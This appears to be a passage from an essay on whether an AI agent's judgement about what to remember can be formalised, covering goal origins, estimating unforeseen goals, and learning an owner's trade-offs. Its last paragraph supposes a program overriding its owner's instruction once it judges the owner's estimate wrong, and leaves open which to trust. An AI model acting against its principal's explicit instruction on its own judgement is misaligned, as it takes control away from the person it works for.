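The strongest part of the case against formalisation is about where goals come from. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only something that can perish has goals of its own, whereas people give a learning program its reward. But if an engineer built a robot that had to find its own power and repair itself, and it came to have goals in this sense, its owner would still have to decide whether its memory should serve those goals. A robot vacuum cleaner might serve its own goals well by remembering every power socket and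 forgetting the dirty room its owner wants cleaned.

### Goals and concepts nobody has listed

The exact statement sums over a list of goals, but no list written today can include every future goal, and some may involve concepts that nobody has yet. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "ontological crisis" for the discovery that an agent's model, or even its goal, relies on categories that don't match the real world. Jaeger and colleagues add that organisms create new possibilities by acting, so the list keeps changing.

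The probability that a new kind of goal will turn up is easier to estimate than what that goal will be. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this probability in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a robot has had 100 requests, and five kinds of request have come up exactly once, the chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about 5/100, or 5%. The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as past ones, and it does not predict what the new request will need.

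*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves which rule is most likely to keep working after such a change. An agent has a rule that works for its present task, and a larger task then adds new correct outputs. These are drawn from *u* candidates, and every subset of the candidates is equally likely to be added. If the rule permits *a* of the candidates, it still works with probability 2^*a*/2^*u*. With ten candidates, a rule that permits eight has a 1 in 4 chance of still working, and a rule that permits five has a 1 in 32 chance.

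This favours the least restrictive rule that performs the current task. The result covers unforeseen tasks but not unforeseen concepts, because someone has fixed the vocabulary of possible outputs in advance. As with the rooms and cupboards, dividing the possibilities differently could change which rule is favoured.

A more practical precaution is to reserve some capacity, mostly for fairly raw records of things the agent will not be able to observe again, since it can't recover observations it has discarded. For example, naval officers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries recorded wind and weather to help them sail, and climate scientists later used their logbooks to study past climates. Leaving the reserved space empty is of limited use, because an agent can usually overwrite its least useful fact when something better comes along.

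Raw records take up space, and most will never be useful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the next goal is new, and a 10% chance that an old photograph would then raise the robot's success rate by 0.5. Keeping the photograph raises the expected success rate by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025, so it should displace other facts only if they are worth less than that in total. A person usually has to guess the 10% and the 0.5, because they depend on goals that nobody has described.

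An agent can also revise its states and goals when it encounters a new concept. This works well for anything it can still observe. If someone unexpectedly asks the agent in the two-door example for the colour of the corridor, it can go back and look. But it cannot recover last year's colour by revising its model if decorators have since repainted the corridor.

### Formalising a judgement or copying it

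Good also remarked that once we know how judgements are made, we stop calling them judgements. Choosing which item to drop from a computer's cache, for example, might look like a matter of judgement to someone who has never heard of Belady's rule. If we always relabel judgements in this way, "judgement can't be formalised" is true by definition, because anything we formalise no longer counts as judgement.

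The remark fits judgement as a skill, such as estimating how often a fact will come up. It fits less well when a judgement sets a goal, such as an owner's view that medicine matters four times as much as stationery. A psychologist might explain exactly how the owner came to that view. A program could use the explanation to predict the owner's view, but not to determine whether it should adopt it.

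Many designers would avoid the question by training a model on human choices. Such a model may formalise the judgement or only copy it, depending on what it has learned. If an owner repeatedly tells the agent to store X1, one model might learn only "store X1" and keep doing so after most of the requests have moved to door 2.

Another model might learn the trade-off behind the owner's choices. Let q again be the probability that the target is behind door 1, and suppose the rooms behind door 2 matter s times as much as those behind door 1. Storing X1 is better when q > s(1 − q), so an owner who chooses consistently should switch from X2 to X1 at q = s/(1 + s). If the owner switches at q = 0.75, s is 3. The model can then choose correctly at values of q that the owner never considered. This formalises the trade-off, but the value of s still comes from the owner's choices.

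Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, would probably count both models as imitations, since both work on a problem someone else has defined. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that people often can't tell a language model's output from a competent person's, but denies that matching a system's computations makes something the same as that system. Its main concern is consciousness, which matters little here because the agent would open the same doors if a copy stored the same bits as its owner in every situation.

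A perfect copy would also repeat the owner's mistakes. Suppose 60% of targets are behind door 1 and the owner stores X1. If the owner thinks all the rooms matter equally, X1 is the right choice. But the owner might instead think the rooms behind door 2 matter three times as much, and wrongly believe that 80% of targets are behind door 1, perhaps because those trips are easier to remember. X1 would be the better choice if 80% were correct, since 0.8 is more than 3 × 0.2, but with the true figure X2 is better, since 0.6 is less than 3 × 0.4.

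A designer can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right, but could find out by asking the owner how often each door comes up and comparing the answer with a log of past requests. If the owner says 80% and the log shows 60%, a program that has learned s = 3 can correct the owner's estimate and store X2, against the owner's instruction. Someone then has to decide whether to trust the program's account of what the owner wants or the owner's own choice.
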